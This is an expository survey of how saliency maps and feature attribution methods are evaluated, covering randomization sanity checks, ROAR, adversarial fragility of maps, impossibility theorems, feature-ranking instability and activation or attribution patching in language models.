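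In their other test, they randomly shuffled the training labels and trained networks to fit more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorized its training set, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Maps from the gradient and SmoothGrad differed substantially from those for a network trained on the true labels, and Grad-CAM's became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps changed this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily accept them. Integrated gradients again kept the shape of the digit, though the signs of many scores changed.

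### Edges and untrained networks

An edge detector is a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those of guided backpropagation. Edges often fall on the object, so viewers can easily mistake a map of edges for an explanation.

A network with one convolutional layer shows where the edges come from. Suppose it slides a 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a gray image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i, j)$ is active and 0 if not. The gradient at a pixel is then

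$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,\,l} w_{kl}\, a_{i+k,\,j+l},$$

where $k$ and $l$ each run over −1, 0 and 1. For a given filter, the gradient depends only on which of these nine units are active. In a uniform region the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it. This holds for any filter, including a random one.

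The architecture therefore shapes the map before any training. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a preliminary paper by the same group, had conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps and that the architecture largely determines those features. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* adds that networks that start from random weights and train on only a single image can remove noise or fill in missing parts, which it takes as a sign that even random networks represent images in a nontrivial way. A map that depends only on the architecture may still be informative about the architecture, but it is no use for finding out what the network learned from the training data or for debugging the network.

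### Objections to the randomization tests

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients in the preliminary paper *A Note about*. About 80% of an MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score zero in every network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between maps. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 if half of their entries are set to zero in the same places. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Two maps made by multiplying one image by different random vectors correlate at 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero. Integrated gradients scores clearly depend on what the network learned, but the usual heatmap hides much of this because it drops the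 signs.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noisy methods have an advantage in these tests, because two unrelated noise patterns count as highly dissimilar and gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise. They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them can't either. Strong activations also tend to contribute the most even after the weights above them are randomized. By their formula, if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of giving the weaker group the larger positive contribution. In ResNet-34, connections that skip layers carry the signal past a randomized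 layer, so the class scores stay similar and the map should too.

Binder and colleagues then compared the methods in an occlusion test, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomization tests. They conclude that randomization can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but cannot rank methods that pass. This seems right, but it doesn't fully defend guided backpropagation, whose maps also stayed the same when every layer, including the lower ones, was random.

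Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task when trained and random networks yield similar maps. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both networks may respond to it, and a good method would then give similar maps for both. They designed tasks in which the correct map is known and should differ from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs.

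In Yona and Greenfeld's examples, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps differed visibly from those of random networks. So guided backpropagation can reflect training in some cases. But they judged the maps by eye, and their tasks force the network to ignore a prominent object. The original failure remains on ordinary photographs, where people mostly use these methods. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a 2020 paper discussed below, found it again on VGG-16, another ImageNet network, for guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and some versions of LRP.

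In 2026, *Playing the Network Backward* extended these tests to transformers by repeating the layer-by-layer randomization on ViT-B/16. Under full randomization, maps from the αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ kept a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original maps, the highest of any method. The paper also compared the backward calculations by treating each one as a probability distribution over routes from the output to the input. These distributions diverged from the originals as soon as the first layer was randomized. The calculation therefore depends on the weights, and the similarity reappears when the routes are summed into one score per pixel. This finding is useful for designing attribution methods, but it doesn't help a user who sees only the map.

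The same paper's main comparison on ViT-B/16 shows how far the standards disagree. Four of its eleven configurations are enough to see this:

| Method | Localization (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Largest change under slight noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| αβ-rule, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
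| Extended αβ-rule, tuned for localization | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

Pixel flipping removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how quickly the output falls. Each of the last three methods is best in one column. The plain gradient, which passed the randomization tests of 2018, ranked last of the eleven methods on all eight of the paper's quality measures.

### What the gradient of a class score describes

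A method can depend on the learned weights and still describe something other than the basis of the network's decision. A classifier usually computes one raw score, or logit, $f_i(x)$ for each class and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

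$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

However, the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$. For example, if two classes have logits $f_1 = 2x_1$ and $f_2 = 0$, adding $g = 5x_2$ to both changes the gradient of the first logit from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 5)$, so $x_2$ now looks like the more important input. But the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is still $2x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect on any prediction. Since $g$ can be any function, the logit gradient can take any form. Many saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, start from a single logit.

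The obvious remedy is to differentiate a probability, the loss or the difference between two logits, because $g$ then cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that the loss gradient can also be unreliable. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$, but can change the gradient with respect to each feature by up to $m\epsilon$. Someone would have to add such a ripple on purpose, or training would have to produce it by accident, whereas the logits of any softmax classifier can be shifted by $g$ without changing the training loss.

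This makes it puzzling that logit gradients of ordinary networks look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also define an implicit model of the images in each class. If all classes are equally common, one can read $e^{f_i(x)}$ as proportional to the probability of image $x$ among images of class $i$, and Bayes' rule then gives back the usual softmax. On this reading,

$$\nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i),$$

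so the gradient points toward images that are more typical of the class. A map might highlight a dog's ears because ears are typical of dogs, even if the classifier tells dogs from cats by something else.

To test the idea, they trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained normally, one with an extra term that pulled the implicit model toward the real images, one with a term that pushed it away from them, and one with a penalty on large gradients. They checked the implicit models by generating images from each network and running a separate classifier on them. The classifier recognized 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% when the implicit model was pulled toward the real images, 16% when it was pushed away, and 80% with the gradient penalty.

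The maps got better or worse as the implicit models did, both by eye and in a test that replaced the least important pixels and measured accuracy. Gradients from two other networks, the one pulled toward the data and the one with the penalty, identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. Much of the information in those gradients is therefore probably about the images, though they may have done better only because smoother gradients are less noisy. The ordinary network's implicit model was also poor, since it gave noisy images a higher probability than real ones. The experiments show that gradients can reflect a model of the data, but not how far they do so in ordinary networks.

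### Removing pixels and retraining

A seemingly more direct test is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much the prediction worsens. But the prediction may worsen whatever those pixels contained, because the altered images are unlike any the network was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem with ROAR (remove and retrain), which ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10 to 90% with the average color, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

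Retraining greatly affects how much accuracy a network loses when inputs are removed. A ResNet-50 with 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.5% when Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining. Networks trained on such images still reached 63.5%. In an artificial problem with 4 informative features out of 16, even the worst possible ranking, which placed the uninformative features first for removal, seemed to work without retraining. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until informative features were removed.

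Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet and on sets of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each condition. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants of it did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring without the added noise gave only a small gain, and they do not explain why the combination works so well.

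The two successful variants may have done better partly because they tended to delete whole objects. The others deleted pixels scattered over the image, which a retrained network can largely reconstruct from their neighbors. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone, whereas Grad-CAM's smooth maps did well. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM but caught up when the researchers smoothed its maps. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so smoothness alone seems to improve a method's score on this test.

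*GANMEX* (2020) raises the more basic objection that ROAR measures new networks, and so identifies the key features of the data set more than those of the original network. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on a label in the corner of the film. A correct map would highlight the label. But if the label were removed, a retrained network could learn to use the lung instead, so accuracy would hardly fall and the correct map would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that features can be redundant, but argue that a large drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered. The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence against a map, and most of the discouraging results are of this kind.

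### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for tiny changes to an image that alter its attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They used 512 images that SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, labeled correctly, and limited how much each pixel value could change, for example to 8 on a scale that normally runs to 255. Each attack follows the gradient of a chosen measure of change for up to 300 small steps. One version lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's center of mass, and a third concentrates the scores in a chosen region. In one case, the network still labeled the image a trailer truck, but the map had moved to a cloud above the truck.

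The attacks worked on the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, though integrated gradients was the most robust. Even with random changes of size 8, the average overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after was less than 30%. The random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps, so individual pixel scores are much less reliable than the general region a map highlights.

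Curvature explains the effect. If $H$ is the Hessian of the class score, a small change $\delta$ to the image changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the map cannot move. For a simple nonlinear model $f = q(w \cdot x)$, the gradient changes in relative terms by

$$\frac{q''(w \cdot x)}{q'(w \cdot x)}\,(w \cdot \delta).$$

An attacker who changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign makes $w \cdot \delta$ equal to $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. For a fixed length of $w$, this sum can grow with the number of pixels, so invisible changes to individual pixels can add up to a large change in $w \cdot \delta$. In this simple model, the same attack also changes the prediction. In deeper networks, the direction that changes the attribution can be nearly perpendicular to the one that changes the prediction, which is why the label can stay the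 same.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that this sensitivity differs between them. They attribute the problem to the network, or to the assumption that one map describes how it treats all images that look alike. Even so, a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy could be misled.

### Whether maps help people find faults

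Imperfect maps could still be useful if they help people notice that a network is faulty. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in networks to test this. In one test, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the background as a shortcut, and it classified backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The maps revealed the shortcut, with similarity to a map of the background's importance ranging from 0.78 to 0.98 across 15 methods, where 1 is a perfect match.

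The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared maps for the same image from networks trained with the right and the wrong label. The maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, so a user could hardly spot a mislabeled example this way.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the conditions:

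| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels, but most said they did so because its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the network that relied on the background, although the maps showed this fault best. Most noticed that the map highlighted an unexpected part of the image, but some recommended the network anyway. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same as for a sound network. People may find it unusually easy to ignore the maps for dog breeds, since many can check the predictions themselves. The result might differ for X-rays judged by someone without medical training.

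In this experiment the fault was visible and the researchers knew where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested what happens without that knowledge. It used networks trained to rely on planted signals, and a study in which only one of two groups of practitioners was told about possible signals. It concludes that maps can expose reliance on a signal if the signal is visible and the user already suspects it. For unknown signals, the methods could not conclusively separate faulty networks from sound ones, even when the researchers had both kinds to compare. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same problem and suggests, more optimistically, that some methods can detect unknown signals. An auditor with a single network has a harder task than the researchers in either study, because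 there is no sound copy to compare its maps with.

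## What theorems rule out for input attribution

When an attribution method fails an experiment, the cause may be the method, the network or the test. A theorem can cover every method with certain properties, including ones not yet invented. One such theorem applies to all complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients.

### One score, many behaviors

Take a function of a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. There is only one feature, so completeness fixes its score at $f(1) - f(0)$, whichever complete method computes it. The following functions all get a score of 1:

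| Function | Score | Slope at 1 | Output if the input rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | rises |
| $2x - x^2$ | 1 | 0 | hardly changes |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | −1 | falls |

One can't tell from the score whether increasing the input would increase the output. Functions that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. For example, $x$ and $|x - \tfrac12| + \tfrac12$ are equal everywhere above $\tfrac12$. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, $x$ gets a score of 1, but the second function gets a score of 0 because it equals 1 at both points.

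Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a theorem about any number of features. Their user wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its value in the input $x$. The user has two candidate behaviors in mind, such as "the output rises with the feature" and "the output falls", and chooses between them by looking only at the attribution scores $\Phi(f)$. Let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be the sets of models that show the first and second behavior near $x$, and let $h(\Phi(f))$ be the probability that the user chooses the second. Two numbers then measure how well the user does:

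$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in F_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly choosing the first behavior, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing the second. The infimum means that each is taken for the model on which the user does worst. A user who ignores the scores and chooses the second behavior with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1 - \tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no way of reading the scores of a complete and linear method does better:

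$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1.$$

This is the precise meaning of "no better than random guessing". The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every model, but it doesn't establish how often users go wrong on ordinary networks.

The theorem assumes only a weak form of linearity: if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score must equal the score for its own function. The baseline may be a single input or a distribution of inputs, but some of it must lie more than $\delta$ away from $x$ in feature $j$, as a black image or a training set normally does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions that show either behavior near $x$ and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. Besides integrated gradients, the theorem covers SHAP, a popular method that averages Shapley values over many baseline inputs.

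The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.1. One model follows $x$ from 0 to 1.1. The other rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then follows $2 - x$ until $x = 1.1$, so it falls near the input. Both models rise by 1 from the baseline to the input, so both get a score of 1, and the user must treat them alike. If the user answers "falls" with probability $h$, the chance of being right is $1 - h$ for the first model and $h$ for the second. By changing the slope of the straight piece, Bilodeau and colleagues can give any local behavior any score. With several features, they add up one such function per feature, and linearity keeps the scores separate.

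Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attribution. In recourse, a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature, such as their credit score, would improve a decision. In a search for spurious features, an auditor wants to know whether the output responds to something irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion did not affect survival, a conclusion that does not follow without further assumptions.

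### Typical models and simpler models

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about averages. An example is the class of models $ax^2 - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. For a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square between 1/2 and 1, the score at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope in 29 to 31% of models. Most models in the class have a negative slope at $x = 1$, so always guessing "negative" without looking at the score would be wrong 31% of the time. The score is therefore almost useless for predicting the slope's sign, even in this very simple class.

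Their experiments used five tabular data sets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks on each data set, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the network's actual response with the one predicted from the attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs at random points near the input, did much better than guessing on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image result is limited evidence against saliency maps, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually read the maps for regions.

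Limiting the curvature of the model does help. If the second derivative of a one-input function never exceeds $M$ in size between 0 and 1, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\big| f'(1) - \big(f(1) - f(0)\big) \big| \le \frac{M}{2}.$$

The three functions in the table have curvatures of 0, 2 and 4, and their slopes fall short of the score by 0, 1 and 2, the most the bound allows. If the curvature stays below 2, a score of 1 guarantees that the output is rising. Limiting only the slope does not guarantee this, unless the limit is so tight that the function cannot curve.

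Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, find the same pattern for several kinds of explanation of models for tabular data. They take the models a user considers possible, keep those that match the observed prediction, and then narrow these to the ones that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, the narrowed set can label the sample in fewer ways than the models that match the prediction alone. By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if gradients and curvature are low. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. The uninformative explanations remain so even if the user collects a finite number of them.

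An explanation can be informative in this sense by ruling out only a few possibilities, which may not answer the user's question. The condition is also hard to check for a large network. The attacks on saliency maps described in the previous section exploit curvature, which suggests that ordinary image classifiers are far from meeting the condition. Günther and colleagues recommend providing information about the model's robustness with each explanation, which seems sensible when that information is available.

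Another way to avoid these theorems is to ask a narrower question. The gradient gives the exact slope at the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues present it as perfectly reliable for detecting sensitivity to small enough changes. But their proof picks the distance $\delta$ separately for each model. For any fixed distance, a function that stays flat for the first half and then climbs steeply has the same gradient at the input as a constant function, so the user still needs a limit on curvature.

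Giving up completeness does not ensure that a score measures the response the user cares about. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose keeping linearity as the only axiom and building scores from very simple functions. In one version, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and all the others vary over their whole range. With only one feature, the score is $f(1)$, which is again 1 for all three functions in the table.

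### Evaluating the model directly

A user who can state their question precisely may not need attribution. For example, they can find out whether blacking out a watermark changes the diagnosis by running the network once more on the edited image. Finding out whether any small change to the watermark would matter takes more runs.

Bilodeau and colleagues work out the cost for models whose output changes by at most $L$ times as much as any feature. The user samples $n$ random values of one feature within a range of width $\delta$ and reports a response if the output ever rises above its reference level. This never gives a false alarm. If the output does rise by $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, the chance of noticing is

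$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $p$ features that vary together, the fraction becomes $(2\varepsilon / L\delta)^p$, so the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with $p$. With $L = 1$, an output change of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a range of $\delta = 0.05$, ten features need roughly 20,000 evaluations for a 90% chance.

The formula is too optimistic if the output responds only at the edge of the range, because part of the neighborhood that would reveal the response then lies outside the range. Evenly spaced values avoid this problem. In the same example, three values per feature are enough to detect every such model, which takes 3 evaluations for one feature, 59,049 for ten, and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, however the evaluations are chosen, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features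 in the worst case. Direct evaluation therefore suits questions about a few features or a few specific changes, and its guarantee requires knowing $L$.

### Completeness and weak dependence

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function $w \cdot x + b$ in each, with $w$ and $b$ varying between regions. The gradient equals $w$ throughout a region. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call a saliency map weakly dependent on the input if, like the gradient, it depends only on the region's $w$ and $b$ and not on where in the region the input lies. They call a map complete if the output can be calculated from the map and the input together, which is a very loose requirement. They prove that no saliency map can always be both weakly dependent and complete.

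The proof is by counting parameters. With $D$ features, the linear function in a region has $D + 1$ parameters ($D$ weights and one bias), but the map has only $D$ scores. If the scores vary continuously with the parameters, two different linear functions must share a map. For instance, $x$ and $x + 5$ both have a gradient of 1, so the gradient and the input are not enough to calculate the output.

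Integrated gradients is complete, so it has to give up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1. With a zero baseline, the scores are:

| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the region where $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$, yet $x_2$ gets the higher score at (1.5, 1.5). The paper calls this counterintuitive, but it is less so if the scores are read as contributions, because most of the path to (1.5, 1.5) runs through the region where $x_2$ has the greater weight. The theorem shows that one number per feature cannot in general represent both sensitivity and contribution.

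The conflict disappears in ReLU networks without biases, where the output is simply $\nabla_x f \cdot x$. For networks with biases, Srinivas and Fleuret add the missing terms:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}.$$

The full-gradient consists of the gradient and the bias terms. Both parts are constant within a region, and together with the input they give the exact output, so the full-gradient has both properties. The theorem does not apply to it because it has more than $D$ scores.

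In the saturation example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the bias outside the ReLU scores 1, while the input and the bias inside the ReLU score 0. These scores add up to the output, but a user who wanted to know how the input mattered learns only that a constant produced it.

A large network also has too many biases to inspect one by one. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore combine the terms into a single map, FullGrad, by taking absolute values, rescaling them and summing across layers. FullGrad beat integrated gradients and Grad-CAM in their pixel-removal tests. But it still gives one score per pixel, so the theorem applies to it, as Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge. It also did poorly at choosing which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, a task that depends on the signs it discards.

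### Ranking correlated features

Attribution scores can be correct for one model and still mislead someone who wants to know which features matter in general. Suppose two nearly identical features both predict the target. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ then predict equally well, but their attribution scores rank the features in opposite orders.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that in such cases no ranking of features can have all of these properties:

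- Faithful: it agrees with the attribution scores of each model.
- Stable: it is the same for every model.
- Complete: it puts one feature above the other in every pair. This is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores.

The premise is that, for any two features in a correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The proof is short. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so the ranking contradicts one model's scores. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer.

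The conclusion therefore depends on the premise. Caraker and colleagues show that the premise holds if the data look the same after the two features are swapped, because the same swap turns any model into an equally accurate one with the opposite ranking. Real features are rarely so symmetric. In simulations where the features had a correlation of 0.5, a difference of 0.2 between their true effects stopped the ranking from reversing. At a correlation of 0.99, the ranking still reversed 48% of the time with a difference of 1. The threshold between these correlations is unclear. At a correlation of 0.9, reversals had stopped at a difference of 0.2 in one of their simulations but still occurred 40% of the time at a difference of 0.5 in another.

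Real data fit the view that reversals in feature rankings need both high correlation and similar importance. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models, each an ensemble of decision trees, on measurements of breast tumors and ranked the features with SHAP. The largest perimeter and the largest area, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places 48% of the time. Mean area and the mean number of concave points, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped only 2% of the time. In a set of loan records, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. Of 77 public data sets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that swapped in more than 10% of cases. These figures come from tree ensembles, but neural networks trained on the tumor data were even less stable. In those networks, 87% of all feature pairs swapped in more than 10% of cases, compared with 37% for the trees.

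The usual remedy is to give up completeness and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues average the scores of many models and treat two features as tied if the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. This can take many models. For perimeter and area, averages over 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero at 50 models, but they had only 50 in total, so they were probably comparing the same average with itself.

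A ranking of features can still be faithful to a single model, but it may not hold for the data or for every model trained on them. In a simulated lending system, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Each reason could still be correct for the model that produced it.

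## Estimating the effect of internal components

Researchers agree on which experiment the scores for a network's internal components should predict, an advantage over scores for its inputs. The experiment, activation patching, replaces one component's activation and measures the change in the output. It is accurate but slow, so researchers estimate its results from gradients and patch only the components that look important.

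### Activation patching

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens through several parallel heads. MLP layers, which each have thousands of neurons, process each token separately.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* demonstrates activation patching on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using a task called indirect object identification. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so the right answer becomes "John". The metric is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

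To patch a component, the researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replacing one activation with its clean value and letting the later layers recompute everything that depends on it. If the logit difference moves most of the way back to its clean value, that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Parts of the network that recognize English or predict a name behave alike on both prompts, so patching them has little effect on the logit difference.

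When Nanda patched the residual stream, patches in the early layers restored the answer only at the token that differs between the prompts, and patches in the later layers restored it only at the last token. The information moved from the differing token to the last one around layers 7 and 8. This shows where the information goes, but not what the model computes from it.

Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose either of two heads can produce the answer alone. Inserting a clean activation for either head restores the answer, so each is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other still produces the answer when one is corrupted.

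The result also depends on the metric and the pair of prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2024) found little consensus on such choices and compared them systematically in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give practical advice on the pitfalls in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose ranking components without a corrupted prompt, using the gradient directions that related prompts and their paraphrases share.

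The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because every patch takes another run of the network. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each token of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of runs further.

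### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let $M(a)$ be the metric as a function of one component's activation $a$, with the prompt and everything upstream fixed, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch makes. Activation patching measures $\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$. Taylor's theorem expands this as

$$\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi,$$

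where $H$ is the Hessian of $M$ with respect to the activation and $\Phi$ contains the higher-order terms. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, $\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta$. The two forward passes supply $\delta$ for every component and the backward pass supplies every gradient. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster in the GPT-2 XL example.

Suppose the metric is $a^2$, where $a$ is the activation, and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3. The true effect is $9 - 1 = 8$. The slope at 1 is 2 and the change is 2, so the first-order estimate is 4. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2 \cdot 2^2 = 4$, which accounts for the rest of the effect. If the patch instead moves $a$ from 3 to 1, the true effect is −8 but the first-order estimate is $6 \times (-2) = -12$, so the same curvature now makes the estimate too large in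 magnitude instead of too small.

On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small, Nanda found the estimate good for attention heads, including their queries, keys and values, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. A linear approximation works best for small changes, but patching the residual stream replaces the entire input to layer normalization. The first MLP layer acts largely as an extension of the token embeddings, whose structure is probably too discrete for a linear approximation to capture. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking them by actual patching.

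### Connections between components

Patching a head changes the input of everything downstream of it. To find out which later components use its output, researchers patch single connections, or edges. Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so patching the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ means adding $\delta_u$, the change in $u$'s output, to the input of $v$ alone. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used to find circuits, is the first-order estimate of this effect:

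$$\hat\Delta_{u \to v} = \delta_u \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial (\text{input of } v)}.$$

Attribution patching on edges still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which matters because edges far outnumber components. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, even when each MLP layer is treated as a single component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

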